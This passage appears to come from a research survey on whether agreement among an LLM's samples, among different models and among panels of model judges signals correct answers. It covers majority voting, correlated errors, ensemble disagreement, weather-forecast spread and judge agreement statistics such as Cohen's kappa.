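GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, had the highest agreement rate but was no more accurate than the mini version. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the most common answer was still wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval: 40% to 56%). On 28% of the questions, every student who tried GPT-4.1 got high agreement and mostly wrong samples, even though their prompts differed.

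Nobody recorded which exact model versions the students used or when, and the students may have shared code. A few GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so some apparent errors may be right answers. The audit included a rerun to check the main result, with recorded model versions, one fixed prompt and twenty samples for each of 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again had a higher agreement rate than the mini version (0.89 against 0.82), and both were right on 48% of the questions. Agreement was again less closely related to accuracy for GPT-4.1, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

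A further check put the same 48 questions to three of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples per question and no control over the temperature. Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three, had an average agreement rate of 0.94. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, it was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. The most common answer was right on 58% of the questions for Opus and 63% for Sonnet, a difference of only two questions. The results are therefore weak evidence that the most capable model in a family is the most misleading, but much better evidence that a capable model's samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer.

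Agreement still helped save computation. In a simulation with the students' samples, stopping as soon as a clear consensus emerged used 60% fewer samples and produced no more errors. Agreement was less useful for choosing between models. Sending a question to a larger model whenever the smaller one's samples disagreed gave the right answer at most 36% of the time, while always using GPT-4.1 mini gave the right answer 40% of the time.

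### When voting makes the answer worse

If a model usually gives the same wrong answer to a question, a majority vote over its samples discards its occasional right answers. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each GPQA question from two small models and compared the accuracy of a vote with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and on 66% for Llama 3 8B, but it still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama.

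Two invented questions show how both results can hold. On the first, a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time and two other wrong answers 10% each. Taking a vote among 64 samples lowers its accuracy from 30% to about 3%. On the second, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of the three wrong answers 20%, and the same vote raises its accuracy from 40% to about 95%. A few gains this large can outweigh many smaller losses.

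The percentages of questions harmed make voting look more damaging than it is, because a fall in accuracy from 2% to zero counts as harm just as much as a fall from 45%. Qwen's majority answer is wrong on about 63% of the questions, and on nearly all of those an occasional sample is right, so voting is bound to lower accuracy on most questions. The finding mainly shows that voting can't correct a model's answers to questions it usually gets wrong.

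The relation between agreement and accuracy is more worrying. The table shows how often the most common answer was right at different agreement rates.

| Agreement rate | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 34% | 30% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 28% | 33% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 53% | 29% |

Llama's answers were no more likely to be right when its samples agreed strongly than when they agreed weakly. Bahuguna doesn't explain this, but a calculation in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) suggests part of the reason. Suppose a model knows the answers to some four-option questions and picks an option at random on the rest. To be right 27% of the time, as Llama was, it needs to know only about 3% of the answers, and nearly nine in ten of its right answers are lucky guesses. No measure taken from the model's own output can distinguish lucky guesses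 from unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC is about 0.56 for Llama and about 0.68 for Qwen. Real models don't pick options at random, but Llama's accuracy is so close to chance that its result is weak evidence about better models.

Althoubi tried weighting votes by various measures of confidence in 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and none did significantly better than a plain majority vote. Bahuguna examined the token at which Qwen2.5 gives its final letter. In samples that went against the majority, the odds of the chosen letter over the next-best option were typically more than 700 million to one. The written working had apparently settled the answer before the model reached that token, so the token's probability shows how firmly the working points to an answer, whether or not the working is sound. Across the whole benchmark, right answers had somewhat more extreme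 odds than wrong ones, but there was no detectable difference among samples for the same question.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Bahuguna's models write out their working, but their developers didn't train them to reason at length, as many do now. Comparing two different models makes it hard to isolate the effect of long reasoning, because they usually differ in size and training data as well. Althoubi avoids this by using two sizes of Qwen3, each of which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning while keeping the same weights, the numbers it learned in training. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode.

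Althoubi measures how alike the wrong answers to a question are with a collision index, the chance that two wrong samples picked at random give the same answer. If there are *n* wrong samples and *nₐ* of them give the wrong answer *a*, then, summing over the different wrong answers:

collision index = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1))

Suppose four samples are wrong and three of them give the same answer. The index is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/(4 × 3), or 0.5. It would be 1 if all four agreed, 1/3 if they formed two pairs, and 0 if they were all different. The calculation leaves out the correct samples, so a model doesn't get a higher index just by being right more often on a question.

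The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons.

| Questions | Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | Qwen3 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
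| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which complicates the comparison. On MATH-500, the smaller model got at least two samples wrong on 117 questions with reasoning off but on only 25 with reasoning on, and those 25 may be unusual. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes produced at least two errors, and the index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. Althoubi also points out that the smaller model gave 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning on and 522 with it off, but this is weaker evidence because a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer different answers anyway.

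Reasoning isn't the main source of the repeated mistakes, however. If wrong answers on GPQA were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the index would be 0.33. For the smaller model it was 0.65 with reasoning off, and reasoning added only 0.12. Althoubi suggests that the effect of reasoning explains why agreement was such a poor guide in Bahuguna's study, but that can't be right for models without a separate reasoning mode.

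Similar errors should make voting less effective. Suppose three of eight samples are right. If the other five all give different answers, the right answer wins the vote, but if they all give the same answer, it loses. Yet voting lost little of its effectiveness overall, because reasoning left fewer questions where the similarity of the errors could matter. On average, fewer than half the samples were right on 37% of questions with reasoning off and on 14% with it on. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the errors a single sample would have made, whether or not the models reasoned. When most samples were wrong, voting seemed to find the right answer less often with reasoning (about 10% of the time against 14%), but there were too few such questions to be sure.

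Agreement remained a good signal in these experiments. For the smaller model, the AUROC of agreement was 0.95 on MATH-500 with reasoning off and 0.92 with it on. On the other four sets, it was 0.87 with reasoning off and 0.81 with it on. So even a signal that misses every self-consistent error can rank answers well if most of a model's errors are of other kinds.

### A stable preference for one wrong answer

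Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, and gives various other answers the remaining 20% of the time. In a batch of fifty samples, about 60% will agree on the wrong answer, even if the samples are independent. Alternatively, one batch might give one wrong answer 90% of the time, and a later batch might give a different wrong answer just as often, perhaps because someone had changed the wording of the prompt.

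Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to measure how much of the agreement a stable preference explains. For each batch in which the most common answer was wrong, they used the model's other batches on the same question to estimate how often it gives each answer. They then simulated independent samples with those probabilities and compared agreement in the simulated wrong batches with agreement in the real ones.

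For the students' GPT-4.1 data, the simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on the AIME. On GPQA, the full-sized model's wrong batches had an average agreement rate of about 0.87, and the simulation gave about 0.79. The average over all its batches was 0.89, so its right batches must have averaged only about 0.92. Simulations that spread the wrong answers evenly reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement.

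Zhang and colleagues also drew their own samples from five open models in the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families. For these samples, the simulations reproduced between 100% and 106% of the agreement on both benchmarks. Some figures exceed 100% because estimating a model's preferences from a limited number of samples makes those preferences look slightly stronger than they are.

This might mean that GPT-4.1 differs from the open models, but the sampling method could also explain it. The GPT-4.1 batches came mostly from different students with different prompts, while each open model answered one fixed prompt in four batches. If the students' prompts led GPT-4.1 to favour different wrong answers, averaging across students would make its preference within any one batch look weaker than it was. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between batches, their simulations more than accounted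 for the agreement on the AIME. Sampling GPT-4.1 repeatedly with one fixed prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

At least for the open models, then, samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. They can be independent draws from a distribution whose most likely answer is wrong, much as people answering one of Koriat's misleading questions can independently choose the same wrong answer.

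### Why one wrong answer might dominate

Tan and colleagues suggest that models may prefer a wrong answer because of common misconceptions in the training data, though they didn't test this. A model that has often seen 1859 in texts about the Suez Canal might well give that date consistently. If models learn such mistakes from similar texts, different models should make the same ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* gives some sign of this. On the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times. About 5 matches would be expected from how often each model chose each letter. But both models might choose a very plausible wrong option without having seen any misleading text, and a mistake in the answer key would produce the same result.

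Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 14B. The Llama model is five times as large and may correctly answer many of the questions that Qwen gets wrong, so the low overlap doesn't rule out a common source of errors. But it suggests that many repeated mistakes are specific to one model, so a different model might catch them.

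Later stages of training may also narrow a model's answers. Developers often train a model to produce answers that people rate highly or that a program can verify. This can make the model much more likely to give a particular answer without raising the chance that the answer is right by as much. Althoubi reports that Soumadeep Saha and colleagues found that training on problems with checkable answers reduces the variety of ways a model continues its reasoning. But they studied only correct reasoning, so their result doesn't show what happens to wrong answers. Althoubi's own experiment doesn't test the effect of training, since both modes of Qwen3 use the same weights. A more direct test would compare one model's wrong answers before and after the later training.

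On multiple-choice questions, a model may also favour an option because of its position. The audit of GPT-4.1 tested this by shuffling the options in 48 GPQA questions. The mini version's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of questions. The full-sized model's accuracy fell from 46% to 39%, and its most common answer was stable on 56% of questions. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

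So some of the agreement on these questions reflects a preference for a letter rather than an answer. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. The right answers were spread evenly over the four letters before shuffling, so a fixed tendency to avoid D wouldn't by itself make shuffling lower accuracy, and with only 48 questions, part of the fall may be chance. Position also can't fully explain repeated mistakes, because models make them on trivia questions and competition mathematics, where there are no options to choose from. Training data and later training are both plausible causes, but neither has been tested well.

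### Rewording the question for newer models

Most of the models in these audits are small or no longer current, and newer ones may behave differently. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) measures the consistency of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 across altered versions of a question instead of repeated samples. The alterations include paraphrases, translations into Spanish, French or German, and added irrelevant text.

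Bahuguna cites results for the same two models on financial questions, apparently from this study. The models answered about nine in ten questions correctly. But 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in 78% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. A model is probably more likely to change its answer when a question is reworded than when it is repeated, so repeated sampling might have missed even more of the errors.

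These figures limit how much reassurance consistency could provide. In 1,000 questions, there would be about 100 errors, 60 of them highly consistent. Even if all 900 right answers were highly consistent too, 60 of the 960 consistent answers would be wrong. Knowing that an answer was consistent would therefore reduce its risk of error from 10% to about 6% at best. In that best case, all 40 inconsistent answers would be wrong, so inconsistency would be an excellent warning.

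### What disagreement proves and agreement doesn't

A waiter who overhears two different figures for the same share of a bill knows that at least one is wrong. If a question has exactly one right answer and a fraction *s* of a model's samples give the most common answer, at least a fraction 1 − *s* of the samples are wrong. When six samples give 1869 as the year the canal opened, three give 1859 and one gives 1896, at least four of the ten are wrong. If all ten agree, they are either all right or all wrong.

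Disagreement is a good reason to check the most common answer, but it isn't enough to reject it. The six samples that give 1869 are right. Even when fewer than half of Qwen2.5's samples agreed, the most common answer on GPQA was right about a third of the time.

How far to trust agreement depends on the model and the questions. If a model is right on 90% of easy questions, and its samples are unanimous on 80% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, then by Bayes' rule the odds that a unanimous answer is right are 9 × 0.8/0.2 = 36, a probability of 97%. If it is right on half of a harder set, and its samples are unanimous on 80% of the questions it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, a unanimous answer is right only 57% of the time. Someone who sees only ten identical answers can't tell which case applies without testing the model on similar questions with known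 answers.

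## Different models and ensemble members

If one model gives the same answer ten times, a user can ask a second model. All of a model's samples come from the same weights, so they tend to repeat the same mistake, such as dating the opening of the Suez Canal to 1859. A second model has different weights, either because its developers trained it on different texts or just because its training started from different random numbers, so its most likely answer may be the correct date, 1869. But both models may have learned the same mistake, so how much the second model helps depends on how often its errors differ from the first model's.

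### Doubt within members and disagreement between them

An ensemble can be uncertain because its members disagree or because each member is unsure. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, sets out the standard way to separate the two when every member gives a probability for each possible answer. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction. Subtracting the average of the members' own entropies leaves the part due to disagreement:

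disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

Suppose one member gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each member's own entropy is about 0.325, so the remaining 0.37 comes from disagreement. If both members give the claim 0.5, the entropy of the average is again 0.69, but so is each member's own entropy, and none of it comes from disagreement. One would expect the second pattern from an ambiguous question, such as the one about the capital of Georgia.

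The difference measures how much you would expect to learn about the prediction by finding out which member made it. Researchers usually treat it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more information would reduce. But it is also zero when every member gives the same wrong answer a probability of 0.99.

The best-known ensembles of this kind are deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017. They trained the same neural network several times from different random starting weights and averaged the predictions. Later studies found that deep ensembles tend to be better calibrated than single networks, which are usually overconfident.

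### Estimating the error rate without an answer key

In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal trained pairs of image classifiers on separate sets of pictures and counted how often the two gave different labels to new pictures. The disagreement rate nearly equaled each classifier's error rate. This is surprising, because two classifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time could disagree on anything from 0% of pictures, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they are never wrong about the same picture.

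Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the rate at which two image classifiers disagree stays close to their error rate even when both learn from the same pictures and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the training data. The error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so one could estimate a classifier's error rate on new pictures without knowing the right labels.

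Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two training runs disagree equals, on average, the rate at which a single run is wrong, if the ensemble of all possible runs is well calibrated. Suppose that for some group of pictures, 80% of runs label each picture "cat" and 20% label it "dog". Two runs picked at random disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these pictures. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the pictures are cats and the rest are dogs, so a random run is wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them. But if only 60% are cats, a random run is wrong on 44% of them, while the disagreement rate is still 32%.

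The condition is hard to check because you need the right labels to find out whether the ensemble is calibrated on the new pictures. Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this makes the argument circular in practice. They also found that ensembles are less well calibrated where their members disagree more, which is where a reliable estimate would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues had already found exceptions when they trained classifiers on one style of picture and tested them on another. Among classifiers that had first learned from a large general collection, the equality failed for those then trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

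Even an exact estimate of the error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose two classifiers sort 100 pictures into two classes, each misclassifies 10, and they disagree on 10. Exactly one classifier is wrong in each disagreement, which accounts for 10 of the 20 mistakes. The other 10 mistakes are on five pictures that both get wrong, so half of each classifier's mistakes are on pictures where the two agree.

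### Spread and error in weather forecasts

Weather forecasters also use ensembles, and they find out within days whether they were right. They run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treat the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. To check this measure, they compare the spread with the error of the ensemble's average forecast. Over many forecasts, the typical sizes of the two should match.

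Rodwell, in slides on the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, explains that in a reliable system the truth can be considered another member of the ensemble. The result about image classifiers can be understood in the same way. If the right label behaves like the label from one more training run, a given run will be wrong as often as two runs disagree. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes another common check, which ranks the truth among the members' forecasts each time. If the truth behaves like another member, it should take every rank equally often. If it falls outside the members' range too often, the ensemble is overconfident.

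The European Centre's forecasts do well on the first check. According to *Flow-Dependent Reliability*, their spread and error now largely match for large-scale air flow in the middle latitudes up to at least ten days ahead. This match is an average over all weather situations throughout the year, so the spread could still be too small in some situations and too large in others.

Even when an ensemble passes this check, its spread is only a rough guide to the error of a single forecast. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, write that even for a perfect ensemble, the correlation between spread and error need not be high. Suppose the spread is 2 degrees and errors follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. The forecast will be within 1 degree of the truth on about 38% of such days and wrong by more than 4 degrees on about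 5%. Whitaker and Loughe say that spread is likely to be most useful when it is unusually large or small.

One could check disagreement among language models in much the same way, by grouping questions according to how much the models disagree and comparing each group's predicted error rate with its actual error rate. Researchers more often report an AUROC, which can be high even when a signal predicts far too few errors.

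### Larger networks may disagree less

Kirsch found that disagreement among an ensemble's members can shrink without the ensemble's predictions getting any better. The effect is easiest to see when the members are themselves ensembles. Suppose half of all trained networks give a claim a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. Two single networks may differ by 0.8. But if each member averages a hundred networks, every member's probability will be close to 0.5, and the members will hardly disagree.

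Kirsch combined 24 separately trained image classifiers into groups of various sizes. Larger groups disagreed less with each other, and their disagreement was slightly less useful for detecting pictures of a kind that the classifiers had never seen. Kirsch then trained small networks of different widths to recognise handwritten digits. The wider networks were about as accurate as the narrower ones but disagreed less, even about pictures of clothes, which they had not been trained to recognise.

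Kirsch suggests that wider networks disagree less because each one already averages over many smaller networks inside it. Kirsch found some evidence for this by switching off different parts of one wide network to extract ten smaller ones, which disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. But Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations could account for the results. Disagreement can also shrink without becoming a less useful signal. In the experiment with digits, it became slightly better at separating digits from clothes as the networks grew wider, even though the average difference in disagreement between the two shrank. These experiments used image classifiers and simpler models, so they don't establish that the same happens in large language models.

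### Five language models and ten tasks

Training several large language models just to compare them would be very expensive. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) instead compares existing models from five developers: Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers wanted to catch the confident mistakes that repeated sampling from one model misses.

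Their method compares answers by meaning. A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists. *Within-model similarity* is the average similarity between answers from the model under assessment. *Cross-model similarity* is the average similarity between that model's answers and those of the ensemble. Then:

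gap = within-model similarity − cross-model similarity

total uncertainty = (1 − within-model similarity) + gap = 1 − cross-model similarity

If a model always gives 1859, its within-model similarity is 1. If its cross-model similarity is 0.4, the gap is 0.6. A second model might give varied answers, with a within-model similarity of 0.5 and the same cross-model similarity. Its gap is only 0.1, but both models have a total uncertainty of 0.6. The total depends only on how much a model's answers differ from the ensemble's, while the gap is the part of that difference that repeated sampling of the model would miss.

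To make the comparison fair, Hamidieh and colleagues used ten answers for each method, either ten from one model or two from each of the five. Each task had 100 questions, and a larger language model judged whether the answers were right. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models.

| Task | One model, ten samples | Gap alone | Total uncertainty, two samples from each of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
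| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Conversations about a passage (CoQA) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German–English translation (WMT16) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Questions from real users (NQ-open) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Questions that may be ambiguous (AmbigQA) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
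| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Questions about scientific papers (QASPER) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

For translation, this report uses averages of the results for individual models, because a second set of averages in the paper is much lower and doesn't match them.

Total uncertainty did better on average on every task, and in 42 of the 50 combinations of model and task. The gap alone was often barely better than chance, but it was most useful when a model's own samples agreed closely. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation between samples, wrong answers had significantly larger gaps than right ones.

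Drawing more samples from one model didn't help as much. In an additional trivia test, twenty samples from one model gave an average AUROC of 0.77, while one sample from each of the five models gave 0.89. Two samples from each model gave 0.87 in that test but 0.82 in the main results, with what seems to be the same set-up, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The method also helped with two larger commercial models on short factual questions, raising the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All these models are now old.

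The practical benefit was smaller than some of the AUROCs might suggest. When the models answered only the 80% of HotpotQA questions on which they were least uncertain, their accuracy was 69% using total uncertainty and 66% using uncertainty measured from their own samples. On TruthfulQA, using total uncertainty instead lowered accuracy from 75% to 73%.

Total uncertainty helped least on TruthfulQA, mathematics and questions about scientific papers. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that such questions often have several good answers, or good answers that can be worded in different ways, so models can differ without being wrong. The gap worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right, and where right answers were alike and wrong ones varied. TruthfulQA may also be difficult because it asks about popular misconceptions. Several models may have learned the same misconception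 and so agree on a wrong answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Another method takes less computation because it needs only one answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run the first model's answer through a second model and calculate how improbable each token is under the second model. In their example, Llama 3 8B wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5 7B assigns that answer a low probability. On multiple-choice questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. Results on trivia were mixed, and for several pairs of models, the first model's own probabilities did better.

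Gorbett and Jana conclude that the second model needn't be more capable than the first, because models of the same size worked well together on the multiple-choice questions. But models of the same size may differ in skill. In one of the most successful pairs, the first model was right 56% of the time and the second 72%. Someone with access to both might do better to use the second model's answers.

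### When models make the same mistake

Comparing models doesn't help when they give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results for hundreds of models from two public leaderboards to measure how often this happens. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

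| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. But models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. One from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after allowing for company and architecture. This may be partly because the questions that better models still get wrong are more often those with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

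Shared errors weaken the signal. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions, both right on 60%, and both wrong on 20%. The table shows what happens as they give the same wrong answer more often.

| Same answer when both are wrong | Questions on which they agree | Right when they agree | First model's errors that disagreement reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67% | 90% | 78% |
| 60% | 72% | 83% | 60% |
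| 87% | 77% | 78% | 42% |

The last row describes a realistic case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The most common answer among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the right answer was often not the most common one.

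Even a large group of models can all get the same question wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. Its actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%. On the questions where all 37 models chose the same wrong option, someone relying on disagreement to detect errors would have had no warning.

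These findings are compatible with the improvements that Hamidieh and colleagues report. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, and question writers often choose them because they are tempting. Models can go wrong in many more ways in an open answer, which may be why Tan and colleagues found that a large Llama model repeated few of a smaller Qwen model's consistent errors. Even when models share many mistakes, comparing them can reveal those they don't share. But five models don't count as five independent sources, just as ten correlated estimates of a suitcase's weight are less informative than ten independent ones.

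### Choosing the members

A good member of an ensemble is about as skilled as the model it checks but makes different mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 open questions and gets 10 wrong. A second model answers the same questions, and any difference between their answers counts as a warning. The table compares three possible second models. The first two repeat none of the 10 wrong answers, while the third repeats six.

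| Second model | Its right answers | Errors flagged (of 10) | Right answers flagged by mistake (of 90) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, different errors | 90 | 10 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Much less accurate, different errors | 50 | 10 | 45 | 0.75 |
| Equally accurate, similar errors | 90 | 4 | 4 | 0.68 |

The weak model catches every error but also wrongly flags half of the right answers. The similar model raises few false alarms but misses most of the errors. In this example the weak model has the higher AUROC, but a firm that pays an employee to check every warning might still prefer the similar one.

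Hamidieh and colleagues' results show signs of both problems. Comparing a model with slightly altered copies of itself brought smaller improvements than comparing it with models from other developers. On school mathematics, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63, probably because they were weaker. But weaker members can't explain why its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.71 on questions from real users, where two of the other models were more accurate. A weaker model can also be useful. When Mistral was the model under assessment, comparing it with a single model less than half its size improved the AUROC.

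Most research on choosing ensemble members aims to make the combined answer more accurate, not to make disagreement a better sign of uncertainty. These aims can conflict, because a member too weak to improve a vote may still give a useful warning. But the research does show that choosing models only for accuracy or only for diversity has risks. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), choosing for accuracy worked badly on competition mathematics, and choosing for diversity worked badly on a broad set of multiple-choice questions. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), an ensemble of the five most accurate models had an error rate of 17.0%, compared with 16.3% for five chosen using both accuracy and the relationship between the models' errors. A method that strongly penalised similarity brought in weak models, and its error rate levelled off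 at around 17.3%.

Two models can look more diverse only because they make more mistakes. If their errors are independent and each model is right 90% of the time, exactly one of them is right on 18% of questions. If each is right only 60% of the time, that figure rises to 48%. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested five measures of diversity on thousands of combinations drawn from 30 models. One measure, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the models' average error rate. After allowing for accuracy, the most consistent finding was that models with more shared errors gained less from voting, though the effect was modest. A vote among three models beat the best of the three in only 10% of combinations, or 19% when the best model was chosen using separate questions.

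Models' probabilities can contain information that a vote discards. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) points out that combining probabilities may help even when every member's first choice is wrong. Suppose one model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If the second option is right, both models choose wrongly, but it has the highest average probability, 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others. Averaging can't help if both models strongly favour the same wrong option. Finding out how often that happens requires testing the models on questions with known answers and counting the mistakes they share.

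## Panels of model judges and questions without one right answer

Counting shared mistakes is easy when the questions have known answers. But developers also need to grade essays, summaries and advice, and often use models as judges. A judge may score one answer on its own, compare it with a reference answer that a person wrote, or choose the better of two answers. In a panel, several judges do this separately and a program pools their verdicts, usually by majority vote for verdicts of "right" or "wrong" and by averaging for scores. When the judges split, the program can send the case to a person.

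*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies panels that accept a database query only when every judge approves it. Suppose each of three judges passes 10% of faulty queries. The panel passes only 0.1% of them if the judges' errors are independent, but 10% if all three pass the same faulty queries.

Averaging doesn't remove a tendency that all the judges share, either. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged the scores of three model judges because it needed more than 10,000 scores for diagnoses by ten models, far too many for its panel of experts. The judges agreed closely with each other but were consistently stricter than the experts, so the study used 300 expert scores to calibrate them.

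### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges can agree often just because both nearly always give the same verdict. Suppose they mark 100 answers as follows.

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 82 | 8 |
| Judge A rejects | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84% of the answers. But each accepts 90%, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% even if they picked the answers to accept at random. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieve:

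kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Here the judges agreed on 84% of the answers and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each judge had accepted half the answers and they had still agreed on 84%, kappa would have been 0.68. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, works for more than two raters. Neither measure shows who is right, and two judges who make all the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

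### Three small judges against one large one

The usual judge in early 2024 was GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at Cohere (2024) instead proposed a panel of smaller models from different developers: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's Command R. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer, as did human graders at Cohere. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human graders on three sets of questions.

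| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost a seventh to an eighth as much. It was hardly better than the best small judge on each set, but its users didn't have to know in advance which judge that would be. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its instructions. Its kappa on Natural Questions ranged from 0.518 to 0.725 across different prompts, and was highest with an instruction not to overthink the task.

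Verga and colleagues also found signs that judges favour themselves. On one set of harder questions, each model that served as a judge graded itself more generously, relative to the human graders, than the other judges graded it. Pooling the three judges' grades made them less uneven.

### Judges and their lookalikes

Judges also favour models that resemble them, so excluding a model from judging its own answers doesn't solve the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The researchers measured the similarity between two models with a version of kappa, which compares how often the models give the same answer with how often independent models of the same accuracy would.

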